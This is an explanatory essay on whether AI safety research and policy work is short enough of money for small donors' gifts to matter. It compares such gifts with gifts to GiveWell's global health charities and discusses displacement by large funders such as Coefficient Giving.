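# Whether AI Safety Is Short Enough of Money for Small Donors to Give

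## Who pays for AI safety work, and what a shortage of money means

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field run experiments on AI models, for instance to find out whether a model will deceive its users. Others work on what the law should require of the companies that build the models. Those companies pay for some of the research. The non-profit part of the field depends on a few large philanthropic funders, above all Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

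A small donor is someone who gives from income or savings, anywhere from tens of dollars to some tens of thousands a year. With so much money already in the field, does a gift of that size add anything, or would it do more good at a charity with a proven programme, such as one that hands out malaria nets? The answer depends mainly on what the next dollar would buy and whether somebody else was about to pay for the same thing, and very little on how much the field receives in total.

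### What a shortage of money means

Plumbline, a hypothetical non-profit, tests AI models for signs of deception. Its director has ranked the coming year's spending. The existing team of four researchers and their computing bills come first, at $700,000. A fifth researcher, who would cost $150,000 and test a model the team has no time for, comes second. A $50,000 workshop of doubtful use comes last. By October, a large funder has promised $700,000.

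Plumbline is then *funding-constrained*, meaning that with more money it would do clearly worthwhile extra work. If the funder had promised $850,000, Plumbline would no longer be funding-constrained, although the director could still spend another $50,000 and would probably ask for it. Nearly every charity can name a use for more money, so an appeal on its own is weak evidence of a shortage. The main constraint may also be something other than money. If the director has advertised the fifth post for a year and found nobody good enough, a gift towards it will go unspent.

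Fundraising appeals often set a baseline target and a higher one for expansion. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, the research group Forethought asked for $2.4 million to cover its baseline budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million for an expansion budget with more researchers, fellowships and events. A potential donor would want to know whether the total raised is likely to be more or less than $2.4 million.

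The *marginal dollar* is the next dollar given, and its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars before it. Plumbline may achieve a great deal per dollar on average, but a gift made in November goes towards the fifth researcher or, if someone has already covered that post, the workshop.

A $500 gift cannot hire a researcher by itself. If Plumbline needs the full $150,000 before it can make an offer, most $500 gifts change nothing and one completes the sum. A donor with no idea where the total will stop has about a 1 in 300 chance of giving that one. On average, the gift therefore funds about 1/300 of a post, the same share it would fund if posts could be paid for in fractions. So a gift's small size alone is no reason not to give it. This argument requires real uncertainty about the total. If Plumbline is certain to fall $100,000 short, the $500 does not help hire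 the researcher.

A large funder ranks projects in the same way across hundreds of organisations, and has to stop somewhere on the list. Its *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar that it will fund. Suppose Plumbline's funder scores the existing team at 30 points per $1,000, the fifth researcher at 12 and the workshop at 3. With a bar of 15, it pays for the team and turns down the researcher. A year later the funder has twice the money and few new applicants, so it lowers the bar to 10 and pays for the researcher too. A private gift towards the researcher's post would have been worth a lot in the first year, but in the second it would only have let Plumbline move on to the workshop. Real funders' scores are less exact, and two grantmakers can easily disagree about the same proposal, but new money lowers the bar in the same way.

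Most US research charities are *501(c)(3)* organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits how much the organisation may lobby. If Plumbline's director wanted to spend the year pressing Congress for a testing law, the usual course would be to set up a sister *501(c)(4)* organisation, which may lobby freely but whose donors get no deduction. For a donor who pays tax at 24% and can deduct the whole gift, giving $1,000 costs $760 if it goes to the 501(c)(3) and $1,000 if it goes to the 501(c)(4).

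### The main funders and their shares

Grant lists, announcements and job advertisements allow a rough estimate of how much the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and, as of August, expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
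| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 3 | 0.5% | no estimate | – |
| Four smaller funders | 20 | 4% | 44 | 2% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | |

Longview advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund, an online platform for funding individual projects, and LTFF, a pooled fund that makes small grants, are the two funders that take gifts from the public. Together they had about $9 million in 2025, or 1.6% of the total. In November 2025, Coefficient gave about four times as much, $36 million,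 in a single grant to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

These figures are rough. Some money is counted in more than one row because funders give to one another. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, and another of the four makes grants through Manifund. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it added in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million in grants already made and a plan to give $1 billion to all its causes. LTFF has not published a report on its payouts for a long time, so its $3 million figure could be well off. Coefficient's $400 million comes from the public grant lists of two of its funds, so it leaves out any private grants. One of those funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so a little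 of the money may have gone to risks other than AI.

The $1 billion for Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2026 is a forecast, and it needs checking because the organisation gave about that much to all causes combined in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts that total at slightly over $1 billion, up more than 50% on the year before. According to Smith, Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, including grants for global health and animal welfare. If $1 billion of that went to AI safety, its share of Coefficient's giving would rise from roughly 40% in 2025 to half. That shift is plausible, since Coefficient's chief executive thinks its early bets on AI have turned out well.

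Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, published a much larger total in October 2026, nearly $3 billion, which adds up gifts over many years. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier version of the tally, at more than $1 billion. Its scope also differs. Weiss-Blatt counts money given to hundreds of groups that press for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, and includes donors who no longer give, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A single gift can change such totals greatly. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, omits from its chart. Weiss-Blatt's figure is useful for judging how much influence a few donors have had on the debate, but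 it is of little help in deciding on a gift, because it includes money that organisations have already spent.

### Rich in total, short in places

A field with $1.8 billion a year can still leave good projects unfunded, partly because grantmakers have limited time. Coefficient listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each, and has some 70 people working on them. Manifund made 234 grants out of $6 million, averaging about $26,000 each. Checking a stranger's request for $20,000 can take nearly as long as checking a request for $2 million from an organisation the grantmaker already knows, so a large funder with limited staff will tend to spend its time on the larger one. Coefficient also finds most of its grants through its own research instead of open applications, so it may never consider a newcomer whom nobody there has heard of.

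It also matters that one funder provides 72% of the money, because a project outside its taste, legal limits or tolerance for controversy has to compete for the remaining 28%, most of which comes from other large funders with similar habits. Lobbying may therefore be short of money even if research has plenty. Small donors matter more in such areas than their share of total funding suggests. The *Overview* gives a rough estimate of only about $1 million a year for AI safety donations by members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their lifetime income to charity. Yet it also reports that about half of LTFF's money in 2022 came from direct donations.

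One person can therefore say that AI safety has plenty of money and another that applicants are going unfunded, and both can be right. This doesn't prove that any particular project is short of money.

### How the supply of money has changed

Little money went to AI safety until recently. The *Overview* cites an estimate of $9 million for all spending on it in 2017. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX launched the Future Fund, which by the survey's estimate had put about $32 million into AI safety by August. The fund had looked nearly as large a source as Open Philanthropy, the main funder, which spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return grants they had received after 11 August, and groups that had hired staff expecting the fund's money had to look for it elsewhere.

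A narrower shock followed in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, stopped funding some kinds of work. Organisations in those areas lost their main funder even though total funding for AI safety was still growing.

Coefficient has since tried to widen its base. In an account for Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna says that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than the couple, about a fifth of its giving. That is real progress, but the money was spread over all of Coefficient's causes. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good) have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The 2025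 shares suggest that they still do in AI safety.

### The Anthropic listing

The largest change is still to come. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) describes it as the largest stock market debut in history. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (Kramer, MarketWatch, 2026) gives 13.4 billion shares outstanding, an offer price of $83, an opening price of $111.50 and a close of $88.30 the following day. The $1.5 trillion valuation matches the opening price, but at the next day's close the company was worth a little under $1.2 trillion.

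Anthropic and its founders have promised a good deal of this to the public. The company has committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At $88.30 a share, the first 5% is worth about $59 billion. The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares, and about half of its employees use the scheme. Including the match and the founders' pledge, the company says roughly 20% of its shares are meant for the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

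Little of this can be sold or given away yet. Celia Rowan's *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a first release for employees, former employees and officers other than the founders, capped at 10% of the group's restricted holdings. Kramer lists the later dates: up to 303 million shares on 15 December and again on 5 January, then up to 353 million on 19 January and again on 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its results for 2026, and the rest in stages over the next year. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, Pollard reports, and the price may be quite different by then.

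None of the terms that Pollard and ABC News report reserves money for AI safety. Anthropic's own example of how the fund could be used is to help workers displaced by AI, and the company says that its safety research sits inside the business because it also has commercial value. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a 501(c)(3), and Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so AI policy campaigns cannot count on it. One of the first gifts expected from a co-founder is to a US government savings programme for children. There is still reason to expect some of the money to reach AI safety. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and people who built a company around the dangers of AI presumably care about them.

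Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe produced the usual estimate of the wave's size in May 2026, when she calculated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Using that estimate, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in the interview with Smith that if the new donors spend 10% of their assets a year, they will give around $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Both figures cover all charitable causes, not just AI safety, and Berger pointed out that even $40 billion would be less than 10% of American giving.

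If AI safety received only 5% of the $40 billion, that would be $2 billion, more than all the funders in the table expect to spend in 2026. But the 10% rate is an assumption, and very rich donors usually give more slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Spending at that pace would also need people and organisations that do not yet exist. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* compares the new capital to the cost of running 100 GiveWells (GiveWell is a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes) and predicts that it will arrive faster than anyone can now absorb it. Asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger replied that "we have basically no idea", since Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each make up their own minds.

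## Comparing the gift with one to a global health charity

Small donors who are unsure about AI safety usually have another recipient in mind, often a charity that GiveWell recommends. Writers at Vox, an American news site, have pointed readers to those charities for more than a decade. Vox opened its Future Perfect section in October 2018 to cover news from an effective altruist point of view, and private donations pay for part of it, according to the entry *Future Perfect* in an online reference work on the movement.

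Vox's *These are the charities where your money will do the most good* (2015) reported GiveWell's first choice, the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The writer gave a little under 60% of their own donations to the foundation and the rest to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people in Kenya and Uganda. The 2022 guide, which AllSides (2022) carried, cited expert estimates that the best charities helping the very poor do 100 times as much good as average ones. In Vox's December 2025 guide, *Want to donate to charity*, Dylan Matthews prefers organisations that can use new money straight away and warns that charities that already have enough "might not do the most good with your extra dollar". In Vox's *Want to help save the most lives possible*, from the same season, Pratik Pawar starts with malaria nets and preventive malaria medicine, which two of GiveWell's four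 top charities provide.

Vox's writers relied on GiveWell throughout those ten years, but only the Against Malaria Foundation was on GiveWell's list in both 2015 and 2025. For the 2026 season, GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* recommends the All Grants Fund, which can pay for anything GiveWell supports, including pilots and research. For the previous three years, GiveWell had instead let donors choose between that fund and a safer one limited to the top charities.

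Matthews's test is about the marginal dollar, so it works just as well for AI safety. To compare the two causes with it, a donor needs a common unit, and lives saved is the obvious one.

### How GiveWell gets to a cost per life

GiveWell (2024) works through an example from Nigeria, where Malaria Consortium gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the malaria season. One course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses, enough for 498 children for a season. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and older children nearby, who benefit because treating the youngest slows transmission. About 70% of these deaths, or 2.9, would occur during the malaria season. Academic studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of those, saving 1.3 lives. GiveWell lowers this estimate to 1.0 because it expects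 other funders to move some money elsewhere in response to the gift.

Only the 46% comes from studies of the medicine. The rest comes from cost records, death rates, modelling and, for the last step, a judgement about how other funders behave.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved for grants made in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for nets. GiveWell (2026) expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save 86,000 lives, at a similar cost of about $5,000 each, even though some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

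These estimates could be too favourable. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) lists two concerns: growing drug resistance, and an observational study of large programmes that found smaller effects than the randomised trials had. The estimates might also count the same frail children as "saved" in several consecutive years, which would inflate the total. GiveWell's *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year* puts that error at about 10%, with a worst case of 80%. Even with errors of this size, nets and malaria medicine would still look like very good uses of money.

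### What AI safety has in place of trials

Nobody can run a trial with human extinction as the outcome, so donors to AI safety rely on grant records, expert judgement and models of risk, all of which are weaker evidence than GiveWell has.

Grant records show whether an organisation did what it promised. If Plumbline hires its fifth researcher, donors can check a year later whether the researcher tested the model and published the results. But donors can only guess whether the company then changed the model, and whether the change prevented a disaster.

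Experts often have to make judgements in a hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that there was no time to investigate all the promising applications seriously, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". It is also hard to evaluate the experts. Giving What We Can examined LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that the fund's managers shut it in 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the earlier verdict does not carry over, because the new fund has new managers and a slightly different remit. Giving What We Can still thinks specialist pooled funds are generally the best way to support this kind of work, where impact is hard to measure.

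A risk model multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the share of that chance that extra work could remove. Both inputs are opinions, so the model is useful mainly for helping a donor see which opinion the answer depends on.

### A break-even sum

If GiveWell's charities save a life for every $5,000, a $1 billion gift to them would save 200,000 lives. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would match that if it cut the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000 (200,000 divided by the roughly 8 billion people alive). A $1,000 gift to GiveWell's charities would save a fifth of a life on average, and the same gift to AI safety would match it by cutting the chance of extinction by one chance in 40 billion.

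| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed from $1 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| $5,000 a life, counting only people alive now | 0.0025 |
| $3,500 a life | 0.0036 |
| $5,500 a life | 0.0023 |
| $5,000 a life, and the safety work has a 1 in 10 chance of mattering | 0.025 if it matters |
| As above, plus a 1 in 20 chance of equal harm | 0.05 if it helps |
| $5,000 a life, counting ten future generations of 8 billion as well | 0.0002 |

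Moving around within GiveWell's range hardly changes the answer. The other assumptions matter far more.

Safety work might not matter at all, for instance because companies ignore it. If the chance that it matters is one in ten, it has to achieve ten times as much when it does. It might also do harm. A safety technique could make a model easier to sell and so speed up the race to build the next one, and a clumsy campaign could put politicians off regulation. If harm is half as likely as help, and just as large, the required cut doubles. If the two are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero and the malaria charity is the better gift. *Choosing a future for humanity*, a Cardiff University blog post, raises this possibility about the far future. Work that helps humanity survive makes a vast miserable future more likely as well as a vast happy one, and if the two effects cancel out, the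 money would do more good at the Against Malaria Foundation.

Counting future people usually favours AI safety, but by less than it first appears, because a child who survives malaria may have descendants too. If each saved child added one person to every later generation, both sides of the comparison would grow in proportion and the break-even point would stay at 0.0025. The last row of the table therefore rests on the assumption that saving children has no lasting effect on population, perhaps because parents whose children survive go on to have fewer.

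The calculation also counts all lives equally. GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, and if such a child has 60 years ahead and the average person alive has 40, counting years instead of lives raises the break-even point by half. The calculation also leaves out every harm from AI short of extinction, and including those harms would lower the break-even point.

Whether a reduction of 0.0025 percentage points is plausible depends on how large the donor thinks the risk is. A donor who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% has to believe that the next $1 billion would remove one four-thousandth of it, which seems a modest claim. For a donor who puts the risk at 0.1%, the same $1 billion has to remove a fortieth, which is much harder to believe of a sum smaller than the field's expected funding for 2026. In both cases, the reduction has to come from the next $1 billion, after other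 funders have paid for the best projects.

### Global health has a dominant funder too

The $5,000 figure is an average, and here too a small donor adds money at the margin. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Four months later it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

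Coefficient had more to spend, so it lowered its funding bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets that bar if it adds a year of healthy life for $100 or less. The old bar was $50, so a vaccination project that adds a year for $80 would have failed it but passes the new one.

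GiveWell uses a different scale, on which 1x is a benchmark that originally stood for the value of giving cash to very poor households. Coefficient estimates that its 1,000x is roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell lowered its own threshold from 8x to 6x earlier in the year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this may allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that GiveWell might otherwise have refused.

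A grant that only just meets GiveWell's threshold is now worth a quarter less per dollar than one that did so in 2025. It is also well below the 16x average of the grants GiveWell made that year. If the cost of saving a life is inversely proportional to these scores, and $5,000 corresponds to 16x, saving a life at the 6x threshold costs about $13,000. One billion dollars would then save 75,000 lives, and AI safety work would need to cut extinction risk by only 0.0009 percentage points to match that. The conversion is crude because GiveWell's scores include benefits such as higher incomes, but a donor who judges AI safety by what an extra dollar would achieve should judge malaria nets in the same way.

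Some GiveWell donors have asked whether their gifts are still needed. In the comments on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, one argued that Coefficient's money covers most or all of GiveWell's expected grants for 2026, which frees everyone else to give elsewhere for a year. Another objected that GiveWell would make more grants if it had more money. The objection looks right, because GiveWell sets its threshold so that it expects to fund everything above it, and extra money lets it lower the threshold and fund more grants.

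Global health also still has plenty of unfunded work. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) claims room for another $4 billion to $5 billion in funding over six years. The charity has an obvious reason to say so, but malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization figure Reid cites, and Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good programmes than it can fund. A small gift to global health is still a good one, though it buys less than it did a year ago.

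### Objections to the comparison

To make this comparison, a donor only needs to judge whether the real reduction in the risk of extinction is likely to be above or below the break-even point of 0.0025 percentage points. Many people distrust the exercise because nobody can measure so small a change, and nobody ever will, but the judgment doesn't require measuring it. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that the next billion would remove a hundredth of it, arrives at a reduction of 0.1 points, or 40 times what is needed. That person could be wrong by a factor of ten and still choose AI safety.

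This reply works only if the guesses are unbiased. A donor who compares dozens of speculative projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. GiveWell can correct its errors when a survey finds fewer nets in use than it expected, and Coefficient cites these stronger feedback loops as a reason for funding GiveWell's recommendations. An AI safety donor may never learn that an estimate was wrong, so it is sensible to lower any estimate that rests on judgement alone and check whether the project still clears the bar.

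Other donors accept the arithmetic and still prefer a sure benefit to a speculative one. A single $500 gift to a malaria charity probably saves nobody, since at $5,000 a life it saves a tenth of a life on average. But thousands of such gifts together are almost certain to save many children, whereas gifts to AI safety could all be wasted for a single shared reason. A donor who cares about having certainly helped, and not just about the average result, therefore has a reason to choose malaria whatever the estimate of AI risk.

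Donors may want to check whether they have thought that preference through. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) describes a donor who moved towards AI risk after deciding that emotion had been the reason for neglecting it. Emotion can also push the other way, and a donor who reads about AI every day may overrate the danger.

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, complains instead that the money circulates among insiders, in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026). That is hard to sustain as a description of Coefficient's whole budget, since Coefficient has promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient has also pledged future equity from its AI investments to malaria nets.

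The complaint has more force within AI safety, where funders give to one another and the same people often advise donors and run charities. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, opens with an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group that Mowshowitz helps with advice and fundraising, and then recommends other places to give. The post is open about the connection, and such overlaps are common in small specialist fields, but they make praise from inside the field weaker evidence than it looks. A donor can give more weight to signs from outside, such as whether AI companies use a group's tests or legislators ask for its advice.

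### Splitting the gift between causes

Many donors would be inclined to split their gift evenly between AI safety and global health. Trevor Levin, in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, argues that splitting gifts between causes suits a large foundation better than one person, mainly because of the amounts involved. When Coefficient puts another billion into global health, the best programmes run out of room for more funding and the rest goes to less effective ones, so at some point the next dollar does more good in another cause. A $2,000 gift is too small to reach that point. If the donor believes a dollar does three units of good in AI safety and two in global health, giving everything to AI safety produces 6,000 units and an even split produces 5,000. Uncertainty about these estimates doesn't change the result if they are already averages over everything the donor thinks possible.

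Even people at the same foundation disagree about how much diversification is worth. Berger sees modest extra value in GiveWell's safer, well-evidenced grants because they balance Coefficient's riskier ones, but his colleague Otis Reid thinks the funding bar already accounts for that.

People who know these arguments well often split their gifts anyway. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, planned to give 80% of his family's 2024 donation to the All Grants Fund and 10% each to GiveDirectly and The Humane League, an animal welfare group, according to GiveWell (2024). There are decent reasons to split. The example with three units and two assumes that a donor can measure both causes on one scale, and someone torn between a duty to people dying now and a duty to prevent a catastrophe may not accept that such a scale exists. Small donors also read the same advice and give to the same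 places, so as a group they can fill a small charity's budget as a foundation can. And some people would give less, or stop giving, if all their money went to something whose results they would never see.

The strength of Levin's argument therefore depends on how much the donor thinks the two causes differ in the good they do per dollar. In the example, splitting the gift loses a sixth of the good it could do, which may be worth accepting to keep up the habit of giving. If the donor believes that AI safety does 40 times as much good per dollar, an even split loses nearly half.

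## Whether a large funder would have paid anyway

Suppose Plumbline's large funder has decided that the group should have $850,000 next year, enough for the fifth researcher. A small donor then gives $1,000. The funder's staff see the gift in Plumbline's accounts and cut their grant by $800. Plumbline ends up only $200 better off, and the funder has $800 to spend on something else. This is *displacement*, which donors often call funging.

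How much that matters depends on what the funder does with the $800:

value per dollar = (1 − f) × s + f × L

Here f is the share of the gift that replaces the large funder's money, s is the value per dollar of the work the gift adds, and L is the value of the large funder's last dollar, which goes to the weakest grant it still makes. In the example, f is 0.8. Suppose extra money at Plumbline does 1.5 units of good per dollar, so s is 1.5. If the funder has other good applications waiting, L might be 1, and the gift is worth 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 units per dollar. If the funder has already paid for nearly everything it likes, L might be 0.1, and the gift is worth only 0.38 units per dollar.

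| Share displaced (f) | Value per dollar if L = 1 | Value per dollar if L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Displacement therefore wastes a gift only when the large funder's spare money does little good. With L at 1, even a fully displaced gift does as much good as the funder's last dollar. With L at 0.1, the gift does less good than that dollar once displacement passes about 36%.

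The Anthropic listing matters to small donors because L will fall if large funders receive money faster than they can find good projects. L could rise again if AI companies lost much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading ones are to lose something like 80% within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily invested in AI. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. After such a crash, large funders would have less to spend, so a small donor's gift would be less likely to free money that nobody needs.

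L also depends on how the donor compares causes. Coefficient funds malaria nets as well as AI safety, so money that a donation frees from AI safety could go to nets. If it did, a donor who thinks AI safety does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as nets would lose a third of the value of the displaced part, and one who thinks it does 40 times as much would lose nearly all of it. Donors who favor AI safety most strongly therefore have the most reason to worry about displacement.

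Organisations rarely know f exactly, but they can say whether their main funder considers other income when setting its grant, and whether it has already decided this year's amount. Giving after that decision only partly avoids the problem, because money left over at the end of the year may reduce the next grant.

A gift can also draw in a large funder's money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source. For such a group, a dollar from someone else can bring in about a dollar from Good Ventures. In that case f is −1, and with s at 1.5 and L at 1 the gift is worth 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 units. This works only if Good Ventures wants to give more and is held back by the group's own limit.

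### Where the gaps were, and which remain

Two lists from the winter of 2024–25 still shape advice to small donors. Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity, named four kinds of work where a small gift need not displace a large one:

- work that benefits from being independent of the major funders
- work they cannot find, check or pay for quickly enough
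- work where the law limits the size of a gift
- work in areas they have decided not to fund

Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, tried to quantify the last of these. He estimated that groups in the areas Good Ventures had left had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the fund's latest round. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million, gave more than $19 million, and still left gaps. In the formula, Todd's estimate of the bar makes s 1.5 to 3 when L is 1.

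In October 2025, Coefficient gave a still higher estimate, saying it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar on AI safety. Small donors may not be able to do as well, because Coefficient offers that advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year. The figure also comes from an appeal for more funders.

All these estimates predate most of the new money. Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and funders other than Coefficient now expect to give about $780 million in 2026, five times as much as in 2025. The bar for getting funded outside Good Ventures has probably fallen, though not evenly.

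Large funders still leave a gap in funding for small, urgent projects because they have few staff for the number of applicants. A researcher between jobs might need $6,000 to finish an experiment before a conference in six weeks. A former colleague who knows the researcher's work can judge that request in an evening, while a large funder might take longer than six weeks to answer. The donor should ask whether the researcher has applied anywhere else, when the answer is due, and what will happen if no money comes. If the experiment would simply finish two months later without the gift, the gift only speeds it up by two months.

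The areas Good Ventures had left by early 2025 included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and groups close to the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI risk. A donor considering these areas needs to know why the funder left them. A foundation may avoid a conservative think tank to protect its own reputation, which has no bearing on the quality of the think tank's work. A more substantial worry is that funding partisan groups will turn the other party against AI safety. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a politician who takes up an already popular policy gains support and the policy loses none, so funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk is a good idea. Its examples are a handful of recent American political fights, such as the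 one over tariffs, which support the argument but don't settle it.

### Lobbying, grassroots groups and candidates

The strongest case that money is still short is in political work. By one count, the AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, and the largest 501(c)(4) devoted to AI safety spent $310,000. Some of the industry's lobbying was about chips, data centres and contracts, but the difference is still very large. Private foundations can give to a 501(c)(4) only under awkward rules that don't apply to individuals, and most corporate matching schemes don't cover such gifts.

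Even so, 501(c)(4) groups vary widely in how much they need individual donors' money. In autumn 2025, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* listed several that were looking for money. One, the Secure AI Project, wanted individual donors, however small their gifts, because they would show that it had broad support. The same list described Americans for Responsible Innovation as less short of money, since Open Philanthropy had made large grants to both its lobbying arm and its charitable one. In 2026 another group, ControlAI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Before giving, a donor should therefore ask how large the 501(c)(4)'s own budget is, since it may be much smaller than its sister charity's, and what the 501(c)(4) would do with another $10,000.

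The most recent appeal for money comes from grassroots groups, which organise members of the public to press for limits on AI. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) writes that these groups, both 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s, have been very underfunded compared with the rest of the field and need money within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and most of the organisations in the post wrote their own descriptions, which nobody checked independently. The post is therefore useful for finding groups but is weak evidence about any one of them. The donor who moved towards AI risk in 2024 took a similar view in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), writing that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research.

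If the shortage is real, a group's tax status matters less than what it does. Large funders may be as reluctant to support a 501(c)(3) that campaigns publicly for a pause in AI development as they are to support a lobbying group. A donor can check whether a group is short of money by asking how many months of spending it has in the bank and whether it has had to turn down work. A group with two months of reserves and a trained organiser waiting to start has a more pressing need than one that would like to grow.

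Gifts to political candidates are the one case where the law mostly prevents a large funder from giving the money that small donors would have given. In the 2025–26 elections, one person could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. The Federal Election Commission will adjust the limit for inflation in early 2027. A billionaire who has given $7,000 can't give the campaign any more, so a campaign that needs $700,000 needs at least a hundred donors. Only US citizens and permanent residents may contribute.

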